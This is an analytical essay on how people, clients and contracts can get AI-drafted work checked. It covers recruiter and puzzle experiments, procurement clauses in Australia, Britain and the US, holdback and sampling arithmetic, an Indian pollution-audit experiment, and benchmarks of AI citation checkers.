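In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, an older, classic experiment on attention, Dell'Acqua hired 181 professional recruiters to review 44 job applications each and select candidates who were good at maths. The recruiters received their hourly rate plus up to $20 for accuracy. Some worked alone, while others had an AI that was right about 75% of the time, about 85% or nearly always, and were told roughly how accurate it was.

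Recruiters without AI spent about 20 seconds on each application. Those with the 85% AI took about as long, and those with the 75% AI took about 10 seconds longer. The paper's title is therefore a little misleading, because the better AI did not measurably make people less attentive than they were without AI, although the weaker one made them more attentive. Recruiters with the weaker AI did not open significantly more of each application, so they mainly spent longer on the same information.

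The effect on accuracy is much weaker. Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, calculates from the published results that recruiters made the right decision 72.3% of the time without AI, 75.4% with the 75% AI and 74.4% with the 85% AI. The last two figures are statistically indistinguishable. The group with the weaker AI did better on a score that took confidence into account, but the difference was barely significant. Collins doubts that this result would replicate, though he is more optimistic about the effect on time. He also points out that recruiters would have beaten all three averages by always following the 85% AI.

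Dell'Acqua's results fit both explanations. Recruiters might spend more time when the AI is worse because they want the bonus or because they trust the AI less. Later experiments give firmer evidence that wrong advice does harm. In Shaw and Nave's first study, people got 46% of the puzzles right without AI and 31% when the assistant was set to give the wrong answer. Participants with more trust in AI followed its wrong answers more often, but this is a correlation, and people who dislike puzzles may be more inclined to trust a machine that solves them.

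In Shaw and Nave's second experiment, time pressure seems to have made people worse at solving puzzles without making them more dependent on AI. Giving some participants only 30 seconds per puzzle cut accuracy from 52% to 39%. But this group consulted the assistant about as often as the other participants did, and accepted its wrong answers at a similar rate (72%, compared with 75%).

People may also find reviewing dull. Brookings' *When people think AI did the creative work* describes an experiment with 1,511 Americans and 2,117 people in the Netherlands, in which participants found a task less meaningful and put in less effort if they thought AI had done the creative part. Reviewers at a firm with this problem could still skim even if the firm raised the penalty for errors and corrected every misconception about the tool.

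An AI reviewer cannot get bored in this way, and it is easier to control what it believes about the error rate. Lijo had one check financial briefs written by AI, and told it that looking up a figure took 3 minutes and missing an error wasted 10 hours. Looking up all nine figures in a brief therefore saves time on average if the chance of an error is above 4.5%. The reviewer did check more when Lijo truthfully told it the error rate was higher, though not in the pattern his theory predicted. The experiment shows how a reviewer behaves when it knows the error rate, but it is only indirectly relevant to people.

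### Freelancers and data workers

Many of these experiments hired people for a few minutes through online platforms. *Knowledge Index of Noah's Ark* (2026) reports evidence from a longer job, in which paid reviewers looked for flaws in test questions written for AI models. The reviewers first received flat pay, then competed in a tournament with bonuses and random audits. After the switch, they sent back or rejected 58% of questions, up from 41%. The audits also found flaws in fewer of the questions that two reviewers had approved, 3.4% compared with 8.7%. This is better evidence of careful checking than the rejection rate, which could have risen because the questions got worse or the reviewers got stricter.

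That is the best sign in this group of studies that incentives improve checking in paid contract work. But it is a before-and-after comparison, so the reviewers may also have improved with practice.

The quality of work can also depend on who evaluates it. In *When an AI Judges Your Work*, Almog, Lippman and Martin (2026) told some online workers that an AI would evaluate their work and others that people would. Workers with an AI evaluator produced more, but the quality was lower for a given quantity. They were also more likely to use outside tools, including language models. The extra tool use did not appear to explain the drop in quality, so these workers may have taken less care. A client that automates its checks on contractors could therefore make them less careful.

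It is much harder to find out how many freelancers, translators, data labellers and software suppliers secretly pass paid work to AI. They have a reason to hide it, and software that claims to detect AI text is unreliable. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (2026) cites research in which detectors often labelled reviews as AI-written when people had written them and used AI only for polishing. Researchers who pay online workers for written answers also worry about undisclosed AI use. *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (2026), a survey of such researchers, asked them whether they had used generative AI to answer it.

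The Australian figure of 51% covers employees, whose employer may have bought the AI tool and encouraged them to use it, so it can't be used as a rate for contractors. A translator who charges a client for human work and delivers unedited AI output has more to gain than these employees from staying silent, but also more to lose if the client finds out.

### How a habit of not checking persists

Most experiments last less than an hour, while the lawyers at Butler Snow had apparently relied on each other's citations for two years without trouble. Hila's model, the delegation-verification dilemma, describes how such habits could form and spread. It draws on evolutionary game theory, which studies how behaviors become more or less common depending on how much they benefit those who adopt them.

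In the model, a person starts with a way of using AI, such as auditing every draft or accepting drafts by default. After each use, they may change their approach depending on how much they trust the AI, how many errors they have noticed and how much work checking seems to take. People who audit drafts notice errors, which gives them a reason to keep auditing. People who mainly want to get through a lot of work seldom check, so they notice few errors and keep trusting the AI. Hila calls this throughput lock-in.

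Colleagues and competitors then make the habit harder to break. Each person gains by leaving the checks to others, as in the prisoner's dilemma mentioned earlier, and once most people skip them, anyone who still checks looks slow. Hila expresses the value of delegating to AI as

*quality of the result ÷ effort + r × number of people who delegate*

where *r* is the benefit of working the same way as one more person. Suppose the effort is 1, and the quality falls from 0.9 to 0.6 as ten colleagues start delegating, because errors pile up and people lose the skill to spot them. If *r* is 0.05, the value of delegating still rises from 0.9 to 1.1. Everyone's work has got worse, and each person has more reason to carry on.

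Lock-in is only one possible outcome. A minority who care about accuracy may keep checking and stop the rest from drifting all the way to lock-in. Or institutions may change the incentives by imposing audits, penalties and rules about recording sources. Hila derives these outcomes from assumptions about what people want and has no data on how often any of them occurs. The numbers in the example are also invented, and a smaller *r* would reverse the result. With *r* at 0.02, the value of delegating would fall from 0.9 to 0.8.

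In Shaw and Nave's first experiment, participants got no feedback, and those who received more wrong answers from the assistant were not significantly less confident at the end. This fits the first step of the model, since it suggests that trust can survive errors that nobody points out, at least for the length of an experiment. This section has no comparable evidence on the later steps, in which the habit spreads from one colleague to another.

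If the habit persists because errors go unnoticed, showing people the AI's mistakes could reduce it more than raising the fine for missing them. Researchers could test this by repeating Shaw and Nave's third experiment, which combined money with feedback, and giving one group only the money and another only the feedback.

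## What clients can write into contracts

A client's contract can address both causes of unchecked output. A refund clause makes errors more expensive for a firm that skips checks to save money. A duty to attach the passage supporting each citation also helps when a lawyer sincerely trusts the tool, because the lawyer has to open the source to find the passage.

Contract terms give the firm a reason to check when they raise the probability of exposure, raise the penalty or lower the cost of checking. Several terms that governments have adopted since 2025 mainly determine whether a supplier may use AI, which affects these quantities only indirectly.

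### Disclosure of AI use

In late 2025, after the scandal over Deloitte's welfare report, the Australian government announced that consultants on its supplier panels would have to disclose any planned use of AI when they bid, according to Oberon Review's *New AI plan for the APS sets out expectations for contractors*. The Department of Finance changed the forms for its consultancy panel in December. Federal departments have to buy management consultancy through this panel, apart from small allowances, mainly A$50,000 or 5% of their yearly spending, whichever is larger.

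The Department of Finance's *Schedule 5* (2025) is the panel's form for requesting quotes. An agency that uses it must either consent to the use of AI or ban it. If the agency consents, bidders must name each AI system, say what they will use it for and how extensively, list any government data they will put into it, and outline their measures for "safe and responsible use". Agencies don't strictly have to use this form, but the Department of Finance's *Management Advisory Services Panel for the Whole of Australia Government User Guide* (2026) tells them to use only the panel's own templates.

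Disclosure can raise the exposure probability a little, since a client who knows that AI found the references also knows where to look for errors. Filling in the form takes little time, but a bidder who describes its AI use in full may lose to one who is vague, because agencies score bids partly on the risks they present, "including in the Service Provider's proposed use of AI Systems". Similarly, people in Schilke and Reimann's experiments were trusted less when they admitted using AI.

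A firm can comply by naming Copilot, describing its purpose as drafting support and attaching the company's AI policy, even if nobody checks the output. Pinsent Masons, Butler Snow and Sullivan & Cromwell all had AI policies when their checks failed. The answers also describe the bidder's plans before the work begins, but Deloitte's team turned to ChatGPT for its citations near the end of the job. The answers only "may form part of the Order", so an agency that wants to enforce them should write them into the contract.

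A client learns more by asking, on delivery, which parts no qualified person has reviewed. Digital Watch's *Australian Finance Department releases internal AI guidance* describes a similar rule for the department's own staff, who must disclose AI use in several situations, including when no subject-matter expert has reviewed the AI-generated content. A supplier could still hide unreviewed work, but it would have to make a specific false statement about the checking.

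British rules leave more to the individual buyer. Under *PPN 017*, a procurement policy note, government buyers "may wish to require suppliers to declare" AI use in delivering a service, so a buyer who doesn't ask may never learn of it.

### Prior consent and bans

Some clients require suppliers to get permission before using AI. Australia's Digital Transformation Agency published model clauses requiring this on 17 March 2025, according to *Legal update no327* from the Australian Government Solicitor, which helped draft them. Agencies can choose whether to use the clauses (Johnson Winter Slattery, 2025). The approval requirement is broad enough to cover even background research, according to Mallesons' *The DTA's Model AI Clauses*.

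American states have written similar terms. Law Insider's contract database entry *Common use of Artificial Intelligence Clause in Contracts* lists 19 contracts that bar sellers from using products or services that rely on AI "without written authorization of the State". The Washington State Department of Enterprise Services' *Template Generative AI Contract Clauses* (2025) offers agencies an optional clause requiring a supplier to stop using AI until the agency approves it.

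A consent clause raises the penalty for undeclared AI use. The client only has to prove that the supplier used AI without permission, not that the work was bad. But the clause doesn't raise the penalty for suppliers who have approval to use AI and don't check its output. It can even discourage firms that use AI secretly from checking, because a record of the checks might reveal that they used it.

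If the client refuses consent, it may have to pay for more human hours. The Australian panel guide tells agencies to consider that excluding AI could make projects slower and more expensive. In the GDPval calculations, reviewing every draft used up most of the time AI saved. On those figures, a ban would have slowed firms that review every draft only slightly. Firms that skip review would have lost much more time, so they had the most to gain from breaking the ban. A ban would now slow careful firms more than it once did, because better models produce drafts that need less redoing.

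Clients will also struggle to catch anyone who breaks a ban. HWL Ebsworth's *Rethinking contracts in the AI era* (2026) warns that AI use may not be obvious from the finished work. At Butler Snow, nobody asked the practice group leader for the required permission, and Deloitte asked its client only about computer code. These cases became public because the rules failed, so they don't show how often people obey such rules. They do show that a client who receives no requests to use AI can't safely conclude that nobody used it.

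### The American clause leaves out most consultants

The US General Services Administration (GSA), which handles much of the federal government's purchasing, spent most of 2026 revising a contract clause on AI. The first draft, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), applied to contracts for "Artificial Intelligence capabilities". Lawyers writing on JD Supra advised contractors to prepare for it even if they only used AI to do other work.

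A second draft in June covered contracts under which a language model would process government data, unless the model's role was "incidental" to the purchase. Suppliers considered this wording too vague. The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement, a trade association, asked GSA in its *Comments on Proposed GSA Clause, GSAR 552.239-7001* (2026) to exclude AI tools that a contractor uses to produce "a professional services deliverable".

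GSA largely agreed. The final clause took effect on 19 October 2026. *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) reports that it applies only when the government is buying AI. Unless the contracting officer decides otherwise, it does not cover AI that contractors use internally without delivering it to the government or giving the government access to it. The clause therefore usually does not apply to a consultancy that drafts a policy report with its own chatbot and delivers a Word document.

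The clause is agency policy until GSA withdraws it or turns it into a formal regulation. It is mainly meant to protect government data but also covers accuracy. A supplier must make "reasonable efforts" to have its model prioritise accuracy and has to acknowledge uncertainty when reliable information is incomplete. The government may run automated tests of the model's truthfulness. Even if GSA extended these duties to consultants' own tools, they would apply to the chatbot rather than the report, which could still be wrong if a consultant misused an accurate chatbot.

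| Rule | Force in late 2026 | Does it cover a consultant who drafts with AI? |
|---|---|---|
| Australia's model AI clauses | Optional | Yes, if the agency includes them |
| Australia's consultancy panel forms | Standard forms for a panel that departments must use | Yes |
| Britain's procurement note | Guidance that leaves the choice to buyers | Only if the buyer asks |
| Washington State's template clauses | Optional | Yes, if the agency includes them |
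| GSA's AI clause | Binding policy for the contracts it covers | Usually not |

### A promise to check, and the records behind it

A client can also ask the supplier to promise in the contract that it has checked the work. This promise is called a warranty. If a consultancy warrants that someone has compared every citation with its source, the client can claim for a breach without showing that a wrong citation led to a bad decision. The warranty raises the penalty for skipping the check, but adds no expense for a supplier that would have done the check anyway.

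How much a supplier must check depends on what it promises. According to a notice from the Department of Finance, Australia's new order forms require consultants who use AI to "conduct quality assurance checks on AI System outputs". A consultant could argue that rereading the draft is such a check. Whatever review Deloitte's staff gave the welfare report might have satisfied that wording. Likewise, a supplier that warrants only that its sources exist need not do the harder work of checking whether they support the text.

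A warranty also does little to make someone check the citations if they sincerely believe a colleague already has. In *Lacey v. State Farm*, lawyers at both firms believed this, and any of them might have signed in good faith. The client can reduce the risk by asking the person who compared the citations with the sources to sign, since that person knows whether they did it.

Records make the promise easier to test. The Australian order forms require consultants to keep "detailed records of the use of the AI Systems", but these may not show whether anyone checked the output. For example, a log may show that an analyst asked ChatGPT for twelve references, but not whether anyone opened them. Under the optional model clauses, according to Mallesons, the duty to keep records ends when the supplier stops using AI. The errors in Deloitte's welfare report came to light seven weeks after the report's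 date, and a supplier with such a duty might have deleted its records by then.

A more useful record would list each source, the page and passage that support the claim, and the name of the person who compared the passage with the claim. If the supplier delivers this record with the report, the client can read each passage next to the claim and look up a few of the originals without having to search for them. Inspection then takes little effort, which raises the exposure probability. The supplier spends a little longer on each citation because it has to save the passage.

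Without such a delivery, the client needs a right to audit, meaning a right to see the supplier's records on request. An audit right raises the exposure probability only if the supplier expects the client to use it. A supplier given two weeks' notice can also produce missing records before the audit, and any checking this involves comes too late for a client who has already acted on the report. Requiring the record on delivery avoids both problems.

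### A large holdback or a small inspection?

Clients can also hold back part of the fee until they accept the work. The Australian panel guide recommends milestone payments, which release money as the supplier completes each stage. A holdback raises the penalty, or at least makes it easier to collect, because the client doesn't have to ask for money back. But a client can accept a report without anyone inspecting it.

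Suppose the earlier consultancy, whose better AI gets 0.2% of 200 citations wrong, charges $100,000. With a $60,000 penalty and a 10% chance of exposure, the $3,000 check saves it only about $1,900, so it doesn't check.

Now suppose the client inspects nothing itself but holds back 20% of the fee, or $20,000, and pays it later only if nobody has exposed an error. The firm's penalty rises to $80,000 and its expected saving from checking rises to about $2,500, which is still too little to justify the check. The client would have to hold back about 37% of the fee to make the check worthwhile.

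Suppose instead that the client holds back only 5%, or $5,000, and requires the firm to record the supporting passage for every citation. The client picks ten citations at random and compares their records with the sources, which costs it $150. Recording the passages adds $2 per citation to the firm's costs, so checking now costs the firm $3,400. A firm that checked nothing has no records and is certain to lose the $5,000. Checking therefore saves the firm that $5,000 plus the original $1,900, a total of about $6,900, or roughly twice what checking costs.

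The client could also skip the records and recheck 50 randomly chosen citations itself, for $750. But the AI is wrong so rarely that an unchecked report has only a 9.5% chance of an error among those 50. If a discovery by the client costs the firm just the $5,000, checking saves the firm about $1,800 in expectation, slightly less than with no inspection, because the client catches some errors that would have cost the firm more if an outsider had found them. The firm checks only if a discovery by the client costs it more than about $18,600, for instance because it also loses the client's business.

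| | 20% held back, no inspection | 5% held back, 50 citations rechecked | 5% held back, 10 records inspected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amount held back | $20,000 | $5,000 | $5,000 |
| Client's cost of inspection | None | $750 | $150 |
| Firm's cost of checking | $3,000 | $3,000 | $3,400 |
| Firm's expected saving from checking | $2,500 | $1,800 if it loses only the holdback; $7,200 if it also suffers the $60,000 penalty | $6,900 |
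| Does checking pay? | No | Only in the second case | Yes |

Inspecting the records works better because it tests whether the firm did the checks, regardless of how often the AI makes mistakes. Yin and colleagues showed that a bonus or spot check based on accuracy gets weaker as the AI improves. The sample of ten is enough to discourage partial checking. If the firm skipped 20 of the 200 citations, it would save $340 but have about a 66% chance of losing $5,000.

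The example overstates the benefit of the large holdback because it assumes that any error that comes to light does so before the client pays. The errors in Deloitte's government reports took weeks or months to emerge, and the Australian department had to ask for its money back. Clients would catch more errors if they waited longer to pay, but the wait would also cost the supplier more. At an interest rate of 10% a year, waiting six months for $20,000 costs the firm $1,000, compared with $250 for $5,000. Honest firms bear this cost too and will probably add it to their prices.

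Firms can also fake records. A consultancy could ask an AI to invent 200 supporting passages, much as the lawyers in *Mata v. Avianca* submitted invented opinions. A client could expose this by comparing ten of them with the original sources. It would be much harder to catch a firm whose software copied real passages without anyone judging whether they supported the claims. That firm would have done the existence check but skipped the support check, and a client who read ten passages would rarely find one that failed. The choice of inspector also matters, since a client without expertise may not recognise an irrelevant passage.

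*Knowledge Index of Noah's Ark* provides some evidence for combining bonuses with random audits. But the employer in that paper changed several terms at once and could judge the quality of the work, which a consultancy's client often can't.

### Refunds, indemnities and suspension

Refunds raise the penalty for errors but don't change the probability of exposure. They also depend on agreement about what went wrong. A consultancy that has to return money for "material errors" can argue, as Deloitte did in Australia and Canada, that false references left its conclusions intact. A contract can avoid this argument by fixing the refund in advance, for example at $500 for each citation that doesn't support the text. Courts in some countries will not enforce such a sum if it is out of all proportion to the client's interest in getting accurate work.

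An indemnity goes further, because the supplier agrees to cover the client's losses. Another clause collected by Law Insider requires a recipient of public funds to "fully indemnify" a health department (DHHS) for any loss related to the recipient's use of generative AI. To use this clause after a bad report, the department would have to show that the loss was related to the recipient's use of AI. That could be difficult if the errors were of a kind that people also make, as in the Wellington report.

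The Australian government's plan promised a clause under which contractors remain fully responsible for their services "regardless of whether generative AI is used in their development or delivery". The Digital Transformation Agency's *Appendix A* gives a deadline of early 2026 for the clause. A client relying on such a clause needs to prove only the error, not that the supplier used AI. The supplier also has no reason to hide its AI use to escape liability, though it may still hide it for other reasons.

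Contracts usually limit how much the supplier can owe. The Australian panel has a default cap on liability, which agencies can change for a particular job. In GSA's final clause, a contractor whose contract ends for cause pays decommissioning costs of up to 25% of the order. A cap can make a refund clause too weak to get the supplier to check. The consultancy in the example would check only if it faced a total penalty of about $97,000. If it would lose $40,000 of future business and its contract capped liability at $50,000, the total could not exceed $90,000, so it would not check even if the contract specified a larger refund.

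For a large supplier, losing access to the whole market may matter more than any refund. The Department of Finance can suspend or remove a consultancy from the Australian panel. Departments must buy nearly all their consulting through the panel, so a suspended firm would lose most of its chances of new federal consulting work. But this threat, too, is weaker when the firm is unlikely to be caught, and the firm may doubt that the government would suspend a supplier that many departments depend on.

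Some contracts require suppliers to report their own failures. GSA's clause gives contractors 72 hours to tell the contracting officer about a material violation, according to the law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*. Such a requirement makes exposure more likely only if the supplier expects to lose more by hiding a problem than by admitting it. If the chance of discovery is 10%, the loss from getting caught would have to be more than ten times the loss from reporting the error.

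### The same duties further down the chain

A supplier may subcontract part of the work. If only the supplier must keep records of its checks, it can truthfully say that it has none for the subcontractor's part. So the client needs the supplier to impose the same duty on everyone below it, which lawyers call a flowdown. HWL Ebsworth's suggested prior-consent clause binds subcontractors as well as the supplier. Arizona contract wording collected in Law Insider's *Common use of Artificial Intelligence Prohibitions Clause in Contracts* requires subcontractors to disclose generative AI before they use it to produce works that the state will own.

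Flowdowns can easily lead firms to collect signed statements instead of checking the work. Under GSA's clause, a contractor demonstrates compliance partly through statements from its subcontractors and documents showing that it vetted them. If each firm signs that the one below has checked the work, the client receives a complete set of statements but still doesn't know whether the citations are accurate. The lawyers in *Lacey* relied on each other in the same way, though without signed statements.

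Passing the records up the chain works better than passing assurances. Suppose a subcontractor writes half of the 200-citation report. If it checks its 100 citations, saving the passages costs it another $200. If it supplies no records, the consultancy must spend $1,500 checking those citations itself or risk failing the client's inspection. The consultancy should also remain liable to the client for the subcontractor's mistakes. Otherwise it could reduce its own penalty by moving the riskiest work to a small firm with little money to lose.

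AI companies are harder to bind than subcontractors. The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement objected that most contractors buy access to commercial models on standard terms and cannot make the developers reveal information or change those terms. It wanted GSA to protect contractors from liability when an AI company refuses to cooperate. PSC (2026), an association of government service contractors, also called it unworkable to pass contract terms on to developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download. GSA's final clause narrowed the requirement to pass terms on, so that it covers only subcontractors that handle government data.

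These are good objections to terms about how developers build a model or what they do with its data. They are weak objections to a duty to check citations. A consultancy cannot make OpenAI explain how it trained ChatGPT, but it can open a cited article without OpenAI's help.

### Instructions to outside law firms

Large companies often give their outside law firms written instructions, known as outside-counsel guidelines, on staffing, confidentiality and billing. A company can use them to ban AI, require consent for its use or set rules for checking its output. Zhang and colleagues suggested that bans may be more common when a lot of money is at stake.

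If a client bans one law firm from using AI, AI output may still enter the case when another firm supplies the outline, as happened in *Lacey*. A guideline requiring a named lawyer to open every cited authority before filing would have covered that outline too, even if nobody knew it came from AI.

Billing rules can discourage the checking that other rules require. The American Bar Association's ethics opinion allows lawyers who bill by the hour to charge for time spent reviewing AI drafts. A client might reasonably refuse to pay for this because it hired the lawyers to get the law right. But the firm would then bear the cost of each check, as it would under a fixed fee, and have a reason to skip it.

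If the client does pay, it should ask for something in return for the hours. It could pay a fixed price for each authority that arrives with its supporting passage marked. At $17 each, the 200 citations in the example would cost $3,400. Like the payment for each image search in *Closing the Motivation Gap*, this rewards an action that leaves a record. But it would also tempt the law firm to cite more cases than the argument needs, so the client could agree on a maximum number with the firm.

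These instructions matter most for work that stays private, such as a memo on whether to go ahead with a merger, because no judge or opposing lawyer will look up its citations.

### What suppliers object to

Suppliers' most general complaint is cost. The Australian law firm Lander & Rogers says that more reporting takes up staff time at agencies and suppliers and may raise the price of services. PSC feared that GSA's clause would burden some contractors disproportionately and asked GSA to phase it in. The Open Contracting Partnership's *Contract clauses* warns public buyers that unrealistic demands can prolong negotiations or make them fail, and that even a strict contract cannot remove all risk.

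The cost of a duty depends on how the client writes it. In the citation example, saving the passages and inspecting ten of them costs $550 in total, about half a percent of the fee. Requiring every analyst to log every prompt would produce far more records but less evidence about the checking. The client also has to count the $3,000 for the check itself, though a client who hired an expert probably thought the price already included it.

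Confidentiality is a more serious difficulty, because a consultancy's prompts and internal documents may reveal its methods or contain information about other clients. The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement also worried that GSA's draft would give the government ownership of material derived from contractors' own data. The client can avoid most of this by asking only for a list of sources with supporting passages, which contains little that isn't already in the report or its references. If a source is confidential, such as an interview with a competitor's former employee, the supplier could show the record to an independent inspector instead of the client.

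Suppliers also object that AI is now part of ordinary software. The Coalition asked GSA how it would treat word processors and office programs that contain AI features or connect to a model elsewhere. The Australian panel forms define an AI system as one that "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs" such as predictions, content or recommendations. Read literally, this could cover search engines, spam filters and predictive text in email, so a consultant who accepts a total ban under this definition may breach it by searching the internet.

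This objection is largely correct, and narrower definitions only postpone the problem, since software companies keep adding AI to their products. But it applies only to rules that depend on whether somebody has used AI. A client can instead require a check of every citation, figure and quotation in the report, however the supplier produced it. Johnson Winter Slattery raise a related problem: the supplier may struggle to check output or keep records when the client provided the data and the systems. The contract then has to specify which of them checks the data, or each can assume the other has done it.

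## Independent, sampled and automated checks

A contract can give the client a right to audit the work, but somebody still has to carry out the audit. Checking everything a second time can cost as much as the first check did. The client can save money by checking only a sample or by using software, and it can hire an outside expert if it lacks the expertise to check the work itself.

### How much a sample can find

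Suppose 10 of a report's 200 citations are false, or 5%, and the client checks 20 citations chosen at random. The first false citation has a 180-in-200 chance of falling outside the sample. If it does, the second has a 179-in-199 chance, and so on to the tenth. The chance that the sample misses all ten is

*180/200 × 179/199 × … × 171/191 ≈ 0.34*

Suppose a report has 200 citations and 10 of them (5%) are false. A client who checks 20 at random finds at least one false citation about 66% of the time. Checking 40 raises this to about 90%. But if only one citation (0.5%) is false, a sample of 20 includes it 10% of the time.

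At $15 per citation, the sample of 20 costs $300. The client can wait to pay for the other 180 checks until the sample turns up a false citation. Sampling is a good way to catch a firm that delivered an error-prone AI's output without checking it. If outsiders would expose the false citations 10% of the time anyway, the sample raises the firm's risk of exposure to about 70%. But passing the sample check does little to show that a report is accurate, because a report with 26 false citations would still pass about one time in 20.

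The sample has to be random. Deloitte's Australian client tested the links in the draft report but missed the invented books, which had no links. In *Johnson v. Dunn*, one supervisor had added all five false citations, so a colleague who sampled only the original drafter's work would have found none of them. A client can also check every source behind the main recommendation and sample the rest, since one false citation behind the recommendation may matter more than ten in the background chapter.

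Sampling cannot reveal what the report leaves out, such as a precedent that defeats the client's case. Checking only that the sampled sources exist will also miss misread sources.

### When the checked party pays the checker

A client without expertise could ask the firm to have an outsider review the work. But the client can't see how carefully the reviewer reads, so the reviewer is as tempted to skim as the firm was. If the firm also chooses and pays the reviewer, it may not rehire one who finds many faults.

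Pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat had this problem. From 1996 a court required highly polluting factories to hire private auditors to measure emissions three times a year and report to the state regulator. An audit firm could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row, and the regulator could decertify it for a false report. But the average plant paid about 24,000 rupees ($480) for an audit, while a proper one cost around 40,000 at a typical textile plant. Auditors probably often skipped measurements and made up the results.

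Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, report a two-year experiment with 473 of these plants. They left about half under the old system. For the rest, they made four changes:

- They assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- They paid auditors a flat 45,000 rupees from a central pool.
- Engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks.
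- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the repeat readings. The most accurate half of auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particles in their smoke, but 59% exceeded it in the repeat readings. Nearly three quarters of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit, where they would attract little attention. Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported about 29% of readings as legal.

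The new system cut these false reports by about 80%, though suspiciously many readings still fell just under the limit. Audit firms that worked under both systems at the same time reported higher pollution at the plants in the new system, so it is unlikely that the experiment had merely attracted more honest auditors.

Average pollution at the plants also fell by 0.21 standard deviations, mostly because of cleaner waste water. Part of this difference comes from a few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group, and limiting their influence reduces it to between 0.11 and 0.14. The share of readings within the legal limit barely changed, because the dirtiest plants made most of the cuts. Those plants had the most to fear from an honest report, since the regulator threatened closure or cut off utilities in over 70% of cases where pollution was above ten times the limit, but in under 10% of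 cases where it was below 1.5 times.

Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes together, so the experiment can't show how much each one contributed. Reported pollution jumped when pay for accuracy began in the second year, which suggests that the bonus had a separate effect. Higher pay alone probably would not have worked. Auditors in the new system earned about 21,000 rupees more per plant, but measuring properly cost them about 26,000 more, so without repeat readings they could have taken the extra money and kept inventing results.

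### From factory chimneys to legal memos

The experiment applies best to checks where a second reviewer who repeats the work should usually get the same answer, such as whether an article contains a quotation. Reviewers may honestly disagree about a legal strategy, and a bonus for matching the second reviewer would then reward the first for guessing a colleague's opinion.

Many of Gujarat's auditors must also have known that their reports were false. The supervisors in *Cork v Smith* thought the quotation was real, so a bonus for accuracy might not have made them look it up. A repeat check would have exposed the errors in both cases.

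Private clients have an advantage over the regulator because they can choose and pay the reviewer themselves, without needing a court or a central pool to separate the reviewer from the firm. Newfoundland did the opposite when it asked Deloitte to review Deloitte's own health plan. But in a small field, the only qualified reviewers may hope for work from the firm under review. Reviewers could also become friendly with firms over time, much as Duflo and colleagues worried that the colleges repeating the readings might eventually collude with auditors. Most plants just over the limit did not clean up, so a client that pays the full fee whatever the reviewer finds should not expect firms to become more careful.

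### When is a second opinion worth paying for?

An independent expert can be expensive, so the client has to decide when to hire one. Garbuz, Procaccia and colleagues (2025) model this decision in *Clause for Concern*. A client hires an agent, who can work carefully or cut corners, and gets a rough first signal of quality for free. For example, a client who buys code from an AI service can see whether the code compiles, then decide whether to pay a programmer to inspect it. The contract states in advance which signals lead to an inspection and what the agent earns after each result.

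An inspection wastes money if its result cannot change what the agent earns. If the agent has only two options, such as working carefully or carelessly, the client never needs to inspect after more than one result of the first signal. For example, if that signal is whether code compiles, the client could refuse to pay for code that doesn't and send only code that does to the programmer for inspection.

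Sometimes an inspection costs too much to be useful. Suppose careful work is worth 2 to the client and takes effort the agent values at 1, careless work is worth nothing, and the free signal gives the client no information about which it received. Without an inspection, the agent works carelessly. If an inspection costs 1, the client pays 1 for it and 1 to the agent, and gains nothing. The client therefore has no reason to buy careful work, even though the two sides together would gain from it.

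Inspecting at random can reduce the cost. In another of Garbuz and colleagues' examples, careful work costs the agent 1 and gives a good first signal 60% of the time. An inspection costs the client 1, and careful work passes it 60% of the time. The agent can instead take one of two shortcuts that require no effort. The first gives a good first signal only 50% of the time. The second gives a good first signal as often as careful work does but passes inspection only 40% of the time.

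If the client inspects after every good first signal, it has to pay the agent about 16.7 for passing both tests, and its average cost is 6.6. The average cost falls slightly, to 6.375, if the client instead offers about 13.3 after a good first signal, inspects 62.5% of the time and withholds the money if the inspection goes badly. Either way, the client pays the agent about six times what the effort costs, because careless work often passes both tests.

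The client might then inspect even less often and pay a larger bonus when the work passes. Garbuz and colleagues show that, if nothing limits the bonus, the client can always save more this way, so there is no best contract. In practice, no client could afford a huge bonus, and few agents would work for a tiny chance of one. A best contract does exist if the client is not allowed to pay more after an inspection than it would have paid without one.

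The agent also has to believe that the inspections will happen. In the earlier example of the consultancy with the better AI, rechecking all 200 citations costs the client $3,000. The recheck is worth about $6,200 to the client if the firm checked nothing, but only about $400 if the firm already checked. A client that decides after delivery whether to recheck will therefore pay for it only if it thinks there is at least a 45% chance that the firm skipped its own check. A firm that has earned the client's trust can then skip the check without much fear of being caught.

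A client who buys many reports can make checking worthwhile for the firm by committing in advance to recheck one in 13, chosen at random. This assumes that an error the client finds costs the firm the same $60,000 as one exposed by an outsider. The policy costs about $230 per report.

### Software that looks for missing sources

Software can greatly reduce the effort of a second check. A program without any AI can test whether a web link works, as *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?* (2026) points out, but deciding whether the linked page supports a claim takes judgement.

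*HALLMARK* (Kim, Brendel and Reizinger, 2026) tested how well AI detects missing or incorrect references, using 2,526 real, altered and invented entries. *Is this Citation on Point?* (Verma, 2026) tested whether models notice when a source does not support a claim. Verma changed either the whole case or only the page number in real legal citations, then gave the models the text of the cited page or case.

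| Checker | Type of error | Errors caught | Good citations wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, without lookups | Missing or incorrect reference | 48% | 5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, without lookups | Missing or incorrect reference | 92% | 16% |
| GPT-5.1 with database lookups | Missing or incorrect reference | 97% | 48% |
| Rule-based program, then Claude Sonnet 4.6 with lookups | Missing or incorrect reference | 99% | 4% |
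| Claude Opus 4.6 | Wrong page, court opinions | 37% | 4% |
| GPT-5.4 with extended reasoning | Wrong page, court opinions | 60% | 13% |
| GPT-5.4 with extended reasoning | Wrong page, legal briefs | 82% | 14% |

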